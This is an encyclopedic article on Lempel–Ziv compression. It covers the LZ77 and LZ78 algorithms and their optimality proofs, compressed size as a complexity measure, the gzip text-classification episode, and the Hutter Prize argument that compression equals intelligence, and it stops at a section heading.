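# Lempel–Ziv compression and the argument that compression is intelligence

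## Lossless coding and the Lempel–Ziv algorithms, 1948 to the 1990s

Lempel–Ziv compression is a family of methods that store data in fewer bits by replacing repeated strings with references to earlier copies. Two Israeli engineers, Jacob Ziv and Abraham Lempel, published the first two methods in 1977 and 1978, and the program gzip and the file formats ZIP, GIF and PNG all use methods derived from them. The methods are lossless, meaning that the decoder restores the original exactly. Because the methods need no advance description of the data, researchers have used them as a rough gauge of how complex a string is and, more recently, as the baseline when testing language models as compressors. Those tests are motivated by a larger claim, that compressing well and being intelligent are fundamentally the same ability. Judging that claim requires a few ideas from information theory, the field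 that Claude Shannon founded in 1948.

### Prediction and code length

Mahoney (2010), in *Data Compression Explained*, splits every compressor into a model and a coder. The model gives a probability to each possible next symbol, and the coder turns the actual next symbol into bits, using fewer bits for likelier symbols. Shannon proved that the best length for a symbol of probability p, called its code length, is −log2 p bits. A symbol with probability 1/2 thus takes one bit, a symbol with probability 1/1024 takes ten, and a symbol that is certain to come next takes none.

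Mahoney uses the digits of π as an example, under a model that gives each of the ten digits probability 0.1. The ideal code length is then 3.32 bits per digit, so writing each digit in four bits wastes space. A Huffman code gives more likely symbols shorter codewords, but each codeword must be a whole number of bits, so it averages 3.4 bits per digit. A Huffman code for blocks of three digits averages 3.325 bits per digit.

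Arithmetic coding removes the rounding almost entirely by coding the whole message as one number. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first symbols in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the part that belongs to the actual symbol, then repeats the process within that part for each later symbol. If A has probability 3/4 and B has 1/4, the message AAB ends in an interval of width 3/4 × 3/4 × 1/4, about 0.14. Specifying a number inside an interval of width w takes about −log2 w bits. Because w is the product of the symbols' probabilities, −log2 w is the sum of their ideal code lengths, and the output exceeds that sum by at most about two bits for the entire file. The decoder runs the same model in step to recover the symbols from the number. Any program that predicts the next symbol with probabilities can therefore be made into a compressor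 by adding an arithmetic coder, and better predictions produce smaller files.

For a random source, the average code length per symbol under the true probabilities approaches a limit as the blocks get longer. This limit is called the entropy rate, written H, and no lossless code can do better on average. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy rate of 0.47 bits per toss. A coder whose model treats the coin as fair uses a full bit per toss, so the wrong model adds 0.53 bits per toss.

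A string can be compressible beyond what a model's entropy suggests. For example, a short program can print as many digits of π as anyone wants. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. It is the limit of compression for that string, but no algorithm can compute it for all strings.

### LZ77: copying from a sliding window

Huffman and arithmetic coding, in their basic form, first need a model of the source. In *A Universal Algorithm for Sequential Data Compression* (1977), Ziv and Lempel addressed the case where no model is available and statistical tests of the source are impossible or unreliable. They wanted a universal code, one that approaches the best possible rate on every source in a broad class without advance information about which source is being coded. Their solution adapts a copying procedure from their 1976 study of the complexity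 of finite strings.

The encoder in this method, now known as LZ77, keeps a window of the most recent text and a shorter stretch of upcoming text. At each step it searches the window for the longest string that matches the start of the upcoming text. It outputs the offset (how far back the match begins), the length of the match, and the symbol that follows the match in the upcoming text. The window then slides forward to include the text just coded. If there is no match, the encoder outputs zero for both offset and length, followed by the next symbol, so it always advances.

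The string ABABABABABAB can be encoded in three triples. The window is empty at the start, so the first two are (0,0,A) and (0,0,B). The third, (2,9,B), covers the remaining ten symbols. The decoder goes back two places, copies nine symbols, then adds B. Only two symbols exist when the copying starts, but the decoder copies one at a time, so when it needs a third symbol, it can copy the A it has just written. A match can therefore start in the window and continue into text that the copy itself is producing, so a single triple can describe a repetition of any length that the format allows.

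Decoding needs no search. The decoder holds the same window as the encoder, follows each offset back, copies the given number of symbols and appends the new symbol. Decoding is therefore faster than encoding, as it is in most later algorithms based on the method.

The algorithm in the 1977 paper differs slightly from modern descriptions. It starts with a window full of zeros, gives a position in the buffer where later accounts give a distance, and uses codewords of fixed length. Ziv and Lempel's example is a string of 24 ternary digits, 001010210210212021021200, with a window of nine digits. The encoder cuts the string into pieces of 3, 4, 8 and 9 digits and writes each piece as a codeword of five ternary digits, for a total of 20 digits. The main drawback Ziv and Lempel named is that a transmission error spreads, because later copies draw on the damaged text.

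Ziv and Lempel's 1977 result does not involve probabilities. They defined a source as a set of permitted strings and measured its freedom by h(m), the logarithm of the number of permitted strings of length m, divided by m. In the worst case, a fixed code book built with full knowledge of the source cannot compress below this measure. They showed that their encoder comes within a margin of it, and that the margin shrinks as the longest allowed phrase grows. Seroussi (2021), in *Lossless Source Coding*, credits the later proof of optimality in Shannon's sense to a 1994 paper by Aaron Wyner and Ziv, which treats sources that are stationary (their statistics do not change over time) and ergodic (one long enough sample shows all of those statistics).

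LZ77 reaches the entropy rate on such sources because of how long a string takes, on average, to recur. A typical string of l symbols has a probability of about 2^(−lH). By a lemma of the mathematician Mark Kac, the average gap between occurrences of a string is one divided by its probability, here about 2^(lH) symbols. Encoding a distance of that size takes about lH bits, or H bits for each of the l symbols copied. The lecture slides *The Lempel-Ziv Algorithms* (2004) trace this argument to a 1989 paper by Wyner and Ziv. The match length and the extra symbol also take bits, but the number per symbol becomes negligible as matches grow longer.

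### LZ78: a growing list of phrases

Ziv and Lempel (1978), in *Compression of Individual Sequences via Variable-Rate Coding*, replaced the window with a numbered list of phrases, in which entry 0 is the empty string. The encoder takes the shortest piece of upcoming text that is not yet on the list as the next phrase. Because it is the shortest new piece, everything before its last symbol must already be on the list. The encoder sends the number of that earlier phrase and the last symbol, adds the new phrase to the list, and continues.

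On the same string as before, LZ78 produces six phrases:

| Number | Phrase | Pair sent | Decoder's text after this pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | (0,A) | A |
| 2 | B | (0,B) | AB |
| 3 | AB | (1,B) | ABAB |
| 4 | ABA | (3,A) | ABABABA |
| 5 | BA | (2,A) | ABABABABA |
| 6 | BAB | (5,B) | ABABABABABAB |

The decoder rebuilds the encoder's list from the pairs, without receiving it. It starts from the same empty entry and adds one phrase for each pair. When it reads (3,A), for example, it looks up phrase 3, which is AB, appends A, writes ABA and stores that as phrase 4.

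LZ77 encoded the repetition as a single copy, whereas LZ78's phrases grow by one symbol at a time, so it takes longer to exploit a pattern. LZ77 usually compresses better in practice, but LZ78 is easier to analyse and its theorem is stronger.

### The theorem and why it holds

Let c(n) be the number of phrases into which LZ78 cuts the first n symbols. For a stationary ergodic source, with probability one,

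c(n) · log2 c(n) / n → H as n → ∞.

The numerator is roughly the size of the compressed file, because the encoder sends c pointers of about log2 c bits each. The new symbol in each pair adds a constant number of bits per phrase, which becomes negligible as the phrases get longer. *Lempel-Ziv Complexity, Empirical Entropies, and Chain Rules* (Merhav, 2025) gives the exact bound from the 1978 paper as (c+1) · log2(2α(c+1)) bits, where α is the number of symbols in the alphabet. A repetitive string has fewer and longer phrases than a varied one, which is why the phrase count later served as a measure of complexity in its own right.

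The proof compares LZ78 with every predictor that bases its probabilities on the last k symbols. It groups the phrases by their length and by the k symbols that precede them. The phrases in a group are all different, so the probabilities that any such predictor gives them add up to at most 1. In a group of g phrases, the average probability is therefore at most 1/g, and the predictor needs at least g · log2 g bits to encode them all, a minimum reached when each phrase has probability 1/g. Adding up the groups gives a lower bound on the predictor's code length for the whole string, known as Ziv's inequality.

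That sum is slightly smaller than c · log2 c, by an amount that depends on how widely the phrases are spread over different lengths and contexts. Because the number of short strings is limited, distinct phrases have to get longer, and a binary string of n symbols has at most about n/log2 n of them. The difference per symbol therefore vanishes as n grows, so in the long run LZ78 does at least as well as the best predictor with a memory of k symbols, for any k. On a stationary ergodic source, the average number of bits per symbol that the best predictor needs falls towards H as k increases. Since no lossless code can average less than H, the LZ78 rate must converge to H.

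Ziv and Lempel also proved a result that does not involve probability. They compared LZ78 with finite-state encoders, which read one symbol at a time and remember the past only through their current state, one of s possible states. EPFL's *Notes on the Lempel-Ziv Algorithm* (2023) give a short version of the proof. For a lossless machine, the starting state, the output and the final state must together determine the input. There are s² pairs of starting and final states, so at most s² different phrases can produce the same output. A string with c distinct phrases therefore requires many different outputs, most of them long, with a total length of at least c · log2(c/8s²) bits. If s is fixed, the 8s² becomes negligible as c grows, which again leaves c · log2 c. The bound holds even for a machine designed for that particular string, and LZ78 matches it in the limit without being tailored to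 it.

The comparison is uneven because LZ78 is not a finite-state machine. Its list of phrases grows forever, although real programs have to clear the list from time to time and start again. Merhav (2024), in *On Jacob Ziv's Individual-Sequence Approach to Information Theory*, explains that LZ78 can be restarted after every block of k symbols and still reach the best finite-state rate, provided the length of the string goes to infinity first and k then grows.

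### Limits of the guarantee

None of this guarantees that a short file will shrink. The worked string has 12 symbols from a two-letter alphabet, so it takes 12 bits uncompressed. By the standard estimate of log2 c + 1 bits per phrase, LZ78 needs 6 × (log2 6 + 1), or about 21.5 bits. An encoder that uses shorter pointers while the phrase list is short needs 17 bits, which is still more than 12. *The Lempel-Ziv Algorithms* has a similar example in which 13 bits become 28.

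If the alternation of A and B continues, the phrases come in pairs of each length, and the same estimate shows when LZ78 starts to save space. At 90 symbols there are 18 phrases and the output is 93 bits. At 132 symbols there are 22 phrases and the output is 120 bits, the first real saving. By 999,000 symbols the string has 1,998 phrases and shrinks to about 23,900 bits, or 2.4% of its original size. This perfectly predictable string has an entropy rate of zero, so LZ78 is still above the limit even after a million symbols, while LZ77 with a large enough window would still need only three triples.

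Convergence is slow on random sources too. The new symbol in each pair takes at least one bit, and phrases are only about (log2 n)/H symbols long, so the excess per symbol is of order 1/log n. *Quantifying hidden order out of equilibrium* (2017) gives this as the general rate for Lempel–Ziv codes. Going from a million symbols to a billion raises log2 n from about 20 to 30, which removes only a third of the excess. However, according to *Scaling behaviour of entropy estimates*, the mathematician Paul Shields proved that no such rate holds for all stationary ergodic sources.

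The conditions on the source also matter. In *The LZ78 Source*, Sagan, Dembo and colleagues (2025) used the algorithm's phrase list to generate data. Each phrase has a coin with its own random bias, and a toss of the current phrase's coin gives the next symbol. The resulting process is not stationary. If the biases are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, its entropy rate is about 0.72 bits per symbol, yet over short stretches the output has the statistics of a fair coin, and no finite-state encoder gets below 1 bit per symbol. An encoder that only matches the best finite-state encoder therefore misses the entropy rate here, though it would reach it on a stationary ergodic source.

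Lempel–Ziv methods compress by finding repetition, so they can also miss a simple rule that produces no useful repetition. One example is the sequence made by writing out all binary strings in order of length, 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000 and so on, without the commas. A few lines of code can print this sequence to any length, so its Kolmogorov complexity per symbol goes to zero as it grows. LZ78 splits it into exactly the strings on the list, each of them new, and saves nothing. Merhav notes that no finite-state encoder can compress it either.

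No code shortens every file. There are 2^n different files of n bits and only 2^n − 1 shorter ones, so a code that shortened them all would have to give two files the same compressed form, and the decoder could not determine which to restore. Mahoney adds that fewer than 0.4% of files can shrink by even one byte. When a compressor cannot shorten a file, it can limit the growth to one bit by adding a flag that marks the data as uncompressed. Compression is useful because the files people keep are a small and very regular minority of the possible ones.

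### From LZW to Zstandard

Terry Welch's 1984 variant of LZ78, called LZW, puts all single symbols in the list before it starts and then sends only phrase numbers, without LZ78's extra symbol. The decoder recovers that symbol from the beginning of the next phrase. On ABABABABABAB, LZW sends six numbers. The Unix program compress adopted it in 1985, and the GIF image format also uses it.

Programmers returned to LZ77 because LZW was patented. Phil Katz designed the DEFLATE format for his archiving program PKZIP, and Jean-loup Gailly and Mark Adler used it in gzip, which they released in 1992. DEFLATE copies between 3 and 258 bytes at a time from the previous 32 kilobytes. It then applies Huffman coding, with one code for literal bytes and match lengths and another for offsets, so that common values take fewer bits.

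The second stage improves compression considerably. Seroussi compared several compressors on a 2,261,865-byte HTML copy of *Don Quixote*. Huffman coding of single characters reduced it to 4.54 bits per character, and plain LZ77 did slightly worse, at 4.63. Gzip, which combines the two, reached 3.52 at its fastest setting and 2.89 at its most thorough, where it searches harder for good matches.

Later formats kept LZ77's copying but used larger windows and improved the entropy coding. Igor Pavlov's LZMA, which the xz program uses, allows windows of many megabytes and replaces Huffman coding with a form of arithmetic coding whose probabilities adapt to the context. Zstandard, which Yann Collet developed and Facebook released in 2016, searches a much larger window than gzip and uses an entropy coder built for speed.

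## Compressed size as a measure of complexity, 1976 to 2026

Lempel and Ziv proposed a measure of a single string's complexity in *On the Complexity of Finite Sequences* (1976), a year before they published LZ77. It counts the steps that a simple copying procedure needs to build the string. The procedure works from left to right, adding one phrase at each step. Each phrase is the shortest piece that has not occurred earlier in the string, so everything in it except the last symbol is a copy of earlier text. As in LZ77, the copy may overlap its source. The number of phrases in a string of n symbols, c(n), is its Lempel–Ziv complexity.

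Lempel and Ziv's 1976 rule divides ABABABABABAB into three phrases: A, B and the remaining ten symbols. These match the three triples that LZ77 produces. LZ78 divides the same string into six phrases, so a phrase count means little unless the parsing rule is known.

A long random binary string of length n has about n/log2 n phrases. Researchers usually divide a string's phrase count, c(n), by this number and report c(n) · log2 n / n, which approaches the entropy rate for a stationary ergodic source. The value tends to 1 for fair coin tosses and to 0 for a string that repeats forever.

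The scale is unreliable for short strings. At 12 symbols, the alternating string scores 3 × 3.58 / 12, or 0.90, which looks almost random. The irregular string 001101001110 splits into six phrases (0, 01, 10, 100, 111 and 0) and scores 1.79, far above the value for coin tosses. The irregular string still has the higher phrase count, as it should. If the alternating string is extended to 1,200 symbols, it still has only three phrases, and its score drops to 0.026.

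### A bound from above only

The output size of any lossless compressor can measure complexity, as a phrase count does. Suppose gzip reduces a file x to C(x) bits. The gzip decoder together with the compressed file is a program that prints x, so the Kolmogorov complexity of x is at most C(x) plus the fixed size of the decoder.

No compressor can give a useful lower bound on a string's Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose a program could certify, for any limit, that some string has a complexity above it. A short program could then search all possible certificates until it found a string certified as more complex than a million bits, and print that string. But this search program would be far shorter than a million bits, so the certificate would be false. *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas, 2026) calls Kolmogorov complexity upper semicomputable, meaning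 that a computation can produce lower and lower upper bounds that converge on the true value, but in general cannot determine when it has reached that value.

The gap between the bound and the true value can be enormous. A compressor that finds no pattern in the digits of π needs about 415,000 bytes for a million of them, while a program of a few hundred bytes can print them all. Pseudo-random generators are an even clearer case. These short programs expand a starting number, the seed, into a stream of random-looking bits. Gzip cannot shrink a gigabyte of good generator output, though the generator and its seed may fit in a kilobyte.

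Even a better compressor would not be expected to shorten the output of pseudorandom generators built for cryptography. A fast program that regularly did so would distinguish the output from true randomness, which cryptographers design these generators to prevent. So although a small compressed file is good evidence that the data are simple, a large one shows only that the compressor used produced no short description.

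### The distance between two files

Compressed size can also measure how much two files have in common. After a compressor has processed x, it can copy strings from x while it processes y, so the joined file xy compresses better if the two are similar. The normalized compression distance (NCD) is

NCD(x,y) = (C(xy) − S) / L,

where S is the smaller and L the larger of the two files' separate compressed sizes. The numerator is roughly the extra space that the more complex file takes up when the compressor already has the other one. The result runs from about 0 for identical files to slightly above 1 for unrelated ones. In an illustration from Hurwitz and colleagues, the string ababa compresses to 4 bytes, and to 5 bytes with babab attached, which gives a distance of (5 − 4)/4, or 0.25. With abcefg attached it takes 8 bytes, and abcefg alone takes 5, so the distance is (8 − 4)/5, or 0.8.

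Gzip can point back only 32 kilobytes, so the measure fails on longer files. If y is an exact copy of x, each symbol in y matches the one a full file length earlier. When the files are longer than 32 kilobytes, gzip cannot reach back to any of these matches, and the distance comes out near 1 instead of 0. *Normalized Information Distance* (2008) gives a corresponding limit of 450 kilobytes for bzip2, which compresses data in blocks, while the statistical compressor PPMZ has no such limit.

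Even within its window, gzip can miss repetition. According to *Information Distance* (2012), PPMZ gave distances of 0.002 to 0.006 between a mitochondrial DNA sequence and itself, whereas gzip gave 0.5 to 1. Mammalian mitochondrial genomes have only about 16,500 letters, so a second copy is within gzip's reach. A likely cause is that gzip tries a limited number of earlier positions for each match. Because DNA has only four letters, many positions match briefly, and the search can stop before it gets to the right one.

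### Classifying text with gzip

In *Less is More* (2022), Jiang, Yang and colleagues used NCD to sort texts by topic. They published a revised version as *“Low-Resource” Text Classification* (2023). Their method uses gzip to compute the NCD between a new text and every labelled example, then assigns the most common label among the k nearest examples, with k = 2. It has no trained parameters, and the published listing is 14 lines of Python.

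They tested it on twelve datasets against neural networks that included BERT, a language model that Google had pretrained on a large body of text. On AG News, a set of news items sorted into four topics, gzip scored 93.7% and BERT 94.4%. On questions from Yahoo Answers, gzip scored 63.8%, below the other methods' average of 72.6%. Gzip beat BERT on all five datasets that were unlike BERT's training text. Four of these were in Kinyarwanda, Kirundi, Filipino and Swahili, and the fifth was Chinese news in Latin letters. With only five labelled examples per topic, gzip scored 45.8% on the Kinyarwanda news and BERT 24.0%.

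Other programmers then found an error in the scoring. When the two nearest examples had different labels, the code counted the answer as correct if either label was right. Sinai (2023), in *gzip knn*, reports that on AG News the two nearest examples agreed on the correct label for 6,003 of the 7,600 test items. They disagreed on another 1,253, and for 1,117 of those, one of the two labels was correct. Counting all 1,117 as correct gives the published 93.7%, but picking one of the two labels at random would get only half of them right, for an expected score of 86.3%. That moves gzip from third place to eleventh among the 14 methods. The best score Sinai obtained with a fair rule was 90.0%, using ten neighbours. A standard linear classifier based on word frequencies reached 92.1% after less than two minutes of training, while computing the gzip distances took over three hours.

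Ken Schutte, who had pointed out the scoring error, also found test texts that appeared in the training data. Nearest-neighbour methods benefit greatly from such duplicates, because they only have to find the matching copy. The table compares the published gzip and BERT scores with those from Schutte's reimplementation of npc_gzip, the program Jiang and colleagues had released. His version uses a single neighbour, so ties cannot occur.

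| Dataset | Gzip, published | Gzip, one neighbour | BERT | Distinct test texts also in training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda news | 89.1% | 83.5% | 83.8% | 23.8% |
| Kirundi news | 90.5% | 85.8% | 87.9% | 90.4% |
| Filipino dengue posts | 99.8% | 99.9% | 97.9% | 100% |
| Swahili news | 92.7% | 85.0% | 89.7% | 0.5% |
| Sogou (Chinese) news | 97.5% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 0% |

Gzip keeps its lead only on the Filipino data, where every test text is also a training text.

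Opitz (2023), in *Gzip versus bag-of-words for text classification*, asked whether the task needed a compressor. He replaced NCD with a simple measure of shared vocabulary. It considers only words longer than three letters, and the distance between two texts is the fraction of their distinct words that appear in only one of them. Over seven datasets with fair scoring and two neighbours, this measure averaged 74.4% and gzip averaged 73.0%. On a large dataset with 100 examples per class, it took about five minutes, while gzip took nearly 16 hours. A linear classifier trained on word counts averaged 87.8%, close to BERT's 88.1%.

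With five examples per topic, gzip kept some of its advantage over BERT. In Opitz's tests with one neighbour, gzip scored 34.0% on Kinyarwanda and 42.6% on Swahili, above BERT's published 24.0% and 39.6%. The trained word-count classifier scored well above both, at 46.1% and 63.9%. Since Opitz's methods ignore word order, shared vocabulary is enough to explain gzip's success on these tasks.

The episode also bears on whether better compression brings better understanding. Across four conventional compressors, Jiang and colleagues found a moderate correlation between compression and classification accuracy, from 0.58 with five examples per class to 0.72 with 100. But bzip2 compressed AG News better than gzip and classified it less accurately. *Neural Normalized Compression Distance and the Disconnect Between Compression and Classification* (2024) extended the comparison to language models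 combined with arithmetic coding, which compress text far better than gzip. Hurwitz and colleagues reported no correlation between compression and accuracy in these experiments. They suggest that a language model's predictions are less useful for measuring similarity because two unrelated texts joined together are unlike anything in its training data.

Compression distances remain useful for data that has no words but in which shared byte strings matter. In Hurwitz and colleagues' own tests, compression-based methods outperformed conventional classifiers by up to 27 percentage points at recognising malware families from a few examples.

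### Tests of simplicity bias

Another line of research uses Lempel–Ziv complexity to test whether systems tend to produce simple outputs. Kamaludin Dingle, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis, in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* (2018), studied rules that turn many possible inputs into fewer outputs, such as the folding of RNA sequences into shapes. Suppose random inputs produce an output x with probability P(x). Anyone who knows the rule can compute these probabilities and give x a code of about −log2 P(x) bits. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) can therefore exceed −log2 P(x) only by the length of a description of the rule and a small constant. If the rule is simple, this gives

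P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x) + constant),

so a complex output cannot be common. The converse does not follow, and a simple output may still be rare. To test the prediction, Dingle and colleagues replaced K(x) with a rescaled Lempel–Ziv complexity, and found that the upper limit on probability fell roughly exponentially with complexity in RNA folding and several other systems.

Mingard and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023; published in a journal in 2025). Their networks took seven binary inputs and gave one binary output. Seven bits have 128 combinations, so a 128-bit string listing the output for each combination fully describes the function a network computes, and there are 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, possible functions. They set a network's weights at random 100 million times and recorded the resulting function each time. Some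 functions came up repeatedly, and these had low Lempel–Ziv complexity. If all functions were equally likely, a sample of this size would almost certainly contain no repeats.

Complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones, so networks with random weights must be very strongly biased towards each simple function before simple functions make up a substantial share of what they produce. Mingard and colleagues found that the bias was strong enough when the weights were small. With large weights, the networks entered a chaotic regime, in which small changes to the input grow from layer to layer, and most of the functions they produced were complex. Mingard and colleagues argue that the strong bias helps explain why trained networks do well on new data, since patterns in real data also tend to be simple.

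Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, object to using conventional compressors such as LZW as evidence for this kind of bias. LZW shortens a string by exploiting repeated substrings, whereas the string's algorithmic simplicity depends on the programs that could generate it. They also see a risk of circularity. If a predictor has learned statistical regularities, and a compressor that detects such regularities compresses the predictor's output well, the agreement may show only that both respond to repetition. They call for tests on strings that are equally compressible but differ in the complexity of the programs that generate them.

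The supporting experiment used 48 binary sequences, each generated by a short rule. Predictors received 16 bits and had to predict the next 64. Context-tree weighting, a statistical compression method, had a much lower prediction loss than a small neural network (0.81 against 6.89), but it predicted only 53.8% of the later bits correctly, while the network predicted 54.4%. A predictor that averaged over explicit rules consistent with the first 16 bits reached 74.8%. The result shows the value of having the right kind of rule available, but it is weak evidence about compression in general. Context-tree weighting and the network were both close to chance in accuracy, and the network's loss was far worse than guessing would give, so the gap in loss mostly reflects the network's overconfidence.

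The studies of simplicity bias can be partly defended, because Lempel–Ziv complexity errs only by making simple strings look complex. A long string with very few phrases has a short description, so if common outputs have few phrases, they are also simple in the algorithmic sense. Some rare outputs might be simple too, in ways that the phrase count misses. This defence is weak for Mingard and colleagues' 128-bit strings, because any practical decoder is longer than the string itself.

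A better reply is to repeat the analysis with a different measure of complexity. Mingard and colleagues also plotted their results against Boolean complexity, the length of the shortest logical expression for a function, which depends on logical structure and not directly on repetition in the 128 bits. The test that Zenil and colleagues call for would go further by checking whether the bias persists among functions with the same phrase count and the same proportion of ones.

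### Text written by language models

Gzip can measure repetition directly, without any link to Kolmogorov complexity. Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *The Statistical Signature of LLMs*, used it this way to compare human writing with the output of language models. In their first dataset, people and six models had continued the same human-written openings. Because longer texts compress better, Hadad and colleagues kept only those of 466 to 489 words. The models' texts were typically more compressible than the human ones, and both were far more compressible than words drawn at random. The difference between human and model texts grew with length. After about 20 sentences, the compressibility of the human texts levelled off, while that of the models' texts kept rising steadily.

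Repeated words do not fully explain this. The texts from OpenAI's GPT models had a comparatively varied vocabulary but still compressed better than human writing, which suggests that the regularity lies in how the words are arranged.

The pattern weakened outside this controlled setting. Articles from Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that a language model writes partly by revising Wikipedia pages, were more compressible than their Wikipedia counterparts, and the gap was clearest at around 50 sentences. Posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, were slightly less compressible than Reddit posts at short lengths, and the difference narrowed after about 25 sentences.

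A classifier distinguished human from model text with 93% accuracy on the first dataset, but it used vocabulary and word-spacing measures as well as gzip sizes. Six of the seven sources were models, so if each contributed equally, a classifier that always answered "model" would be right 86% of the time.

### Practical rules

Comparisons should use texts of equal length. A compressor has little to copy from at the start of a file, and gzip adds at least 18 bytes of header and checksum, so short files look more complex than they are. NCD is also coarse on short texts because compressed sizes are whole bytes. In Sinai's AG News distances, only 2.4% of the values in each column were unique.

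A shuffled copy of each text makes a good control. Shuffling the characters keeps their frequencies but destroys their order, so the difference in compressed size shows how much the order contributes. Without this control, uneven letter frequencies can look like structure. For example, Huffman coding of single characters ignores order, yet it shrank *Don Quixote* by more than 40%. Hadad and colleagues shuffled words within sentences, which isolates the effect of word order.

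Trying several compressors that work in different ways, with windows large enough for the data, is also worthwhile. Each gives an upper bound on Kolmogorov complexity, so the smallest result, after allowing for the size of the decoders, is the most informative. The choice of compressor also affects classification. Hurwitz and colleagues varied the compressor, the distance formula and the prediction rule, and improved on the standard gzip method by 17 percentage points on AG News with the same amount of training data.

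## The Hutter Prize and the claim that compression is intelligence, 1999 to 2026

The gzip experiments tested compressors on a narrow task. The claim that compression and intelligence are the same ability rests on a broader, theoretical argument. Matt Mahoney made the case for text in 1999, and from 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter developed a general theory of intelligent agents that supports it. In 2006 Hutter began offering money to anyone who could compress a sample of Wikipedia better than the previous record. The argument has four steps:

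1. Good predictors are good compressors, and good compressors are good predictors (a theorem).
2. The shortest programs that reproduce past data give the best predictions of what comes next (a theorem, with some qualifications, but only for a predictor with unlimited computation).
3. An agent that plans with such predictions does well in a wide range of environments (a theorem about a weighted average, again with unlimited computation).
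4. A program that compresses human knowledge into a smaller file is therefore more intelligent (a conjecture).

### From prediction to action

Arithmetic coding turns predictions into short files. A code also implies predictions, since using three more bits for one continuation than for another amounts to giving it one-eighth the probability. But this equivalence concerns the total number of bits, so a bit saved on a comma counts as much as a bit saved on a historical date.

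In *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, the Hutter Prize's list of questions and answers, Hutter points out that someone who recognises the digits of π can both compress them and predict the next one.

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff turned this idea into a general method of prediction. His ideal predictor combines every program whose output begins with the data seen so far, giving a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ). It predicts the next symbol by averaging their predictions with these weights. Suppose a program of K bits describes the true source, which may be random. The predictor gives that source a weight of about 2^(−K), so it assigns any string at least about 2^(−K) times the string's true probability. Its code length, the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns, therefore exceeds the ideal by at most about K bits, however long the data. If K is 1,000, the predictor uses at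 most about 1,000 extra bits over a billion symbols, so nearly all its predictions must be close to the best possible.

This guarantee applies to the whole mixture. A predictor that relies on the single shortest description also succeeds in the long run, but the known limits on its errors are much weaker. No computer can run Solomonoff's method exactly, because some programs never halt and no general procedure can identify them all.

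Hutter combined the mixture with planning in a theoretical agent called AIXI. Each program q now represents a possible environment, which receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. AIXI discards the programs that contradict its experience and follows the policy π with the highest value of

Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) · R(π, q),

where R(π, q) is the total reward that the policy would earn in environment q. Suppose only two programs remain. In the first, 10 bits long, pressing the left button earns one point. In the other, 12 bits long, pressing the right button earns three. The shorter program has four times the weight, so left scores 4 and right scores 3, and AIXI presses left. If the right button earned five points, AIXI would press that instead.

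By construction, no agent earns a higher average reward than AIXI when simpler environments are given more weight. Shane Legg and Hutter later based a definition of intelligence on this average, so AIXI is the most intelligent agent partly by definition. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure simplicity. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that a bad choice of language can make AIXI stick to one course of action and never explore. In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues built a practical, small-scale approximation of AIXI that used context-tree weighting to make predictions and learned simple games, including a version of Pac-Man.

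None of these theorems compares two real compressors. They leave open whether a compressor whose output is 1% smaller than its rival's would also act better if connected to a planner. Hutter argues that it should, because acting well depends on predicting well.

### Why text might test understanding

Mahoney chose text because almost any kind of knowledge can help to predict it. *Large Text Compression Benchmark* describes the basic problem as telling likely strings, such as "recognize speech", from unlikely ones, such as the similar-sounding "reckon eyes peach". In 1999, Mahoney argued that a model that knew the probability of every possible conversation would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. The model could calculate the probability of an answer by dividing the probability of the question followed by that answer by the probability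 of the question alone. It could then choose each answer as often as people do. The argument holds for a perfect model but doesn't show how much of this ability an imperfect one would have.

Hutter illustrates partial knowledge by removing twelve words from a Wikipedia passage about HTML and XML. Simple pattern matching suggests that the words missing before "documents" are HTML and XML. A reader who knows English can also work out "represented" from the grammar, and "two" by counting the items in a list. An expert in markup languages can fill in "attribute values". With each level of knowledge, more of the text becomes predictable, so the passage takes fewer bits to encode.

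In his lecture slides *The Hutter Prize*, however, Fraser (2026) argues that a model of meaning, or of how a text's argument is organised, adds more to the size of the program than it saves in the compressed file.

Compressors are also hard to compare with people. Shannon's experiments suggested that English contains between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information per character, or 75 to 163 megabytes for a billion characters. Hutter takes 75 megabytes as the size that humans might reach. Ppmonstr, a program that predicts characters from counts of what followed similar contexts, already compresses enwik9 to 157 megabytes. A result in the human range is therefore poor evidence of understanding, especially since about a quarter of the file is links, tables and other markup.

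### The rules and their reasons

The prize began with enwik8 and a nominal fund of €50,000. In 2020 Hutter switched to enwik9 and raised the fund to €500,000. An entry x% smaller than the record earns x% of the fund, and the improvement must be at least 1%.

All contestants compress the same file and must restore it exactly, so anyone can check the score. Hutter decided against a secret test file because it might leak and because a very large model could have been trained on the same text from another source. Programs must also run without a network connection or outside data.

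The size of the program counts because a contestant could otherwise put all of enwik9 inside the decompressor and submit an empty archive. For a model M and data X, the quantity to minimise is

L(M) + log2(1/P(X|M)),

the length of the model plus the code length of the data under it. A model that stores the whole file makes the second term zero but gains nothing overall. A model that treats all files as equally likely is tiny but saves nothing either. Good models lie between these extremes.

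The Hutter Prize rules count the size of the compressor as well as the self-extracting archive it produces. Hutter regards compression as the stage at which a program learns, and he wants contestants to demonstrate it. If the compressor's size didn't count, they could prepare an archive in advance on powerful hardware and hide it in the compressor.

Each program may use at most 10 gigabytes of memory and 100 gigabytes of disk space, and no graphics processor (GPU). It must finish within 70,000/T hours, where T is the machine's score on the Geekbench 5 speed test. On the Intel test laptop, that is about 49 hours. Hutter wants to reward ideas over spending. One early winner had to cycle about eight kilometres to reach a computer with 512 megabytes of memory. Hutter excludes GPUs mainly because they favour methods that perform the same operation on many numbers at once.

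Since 2020, winners have also had to publish their source code. Alexander Rhatushnyak had won all four enwik8 awards without releasing his, which made it hard for others to build on his work.

### Context mixing and the record

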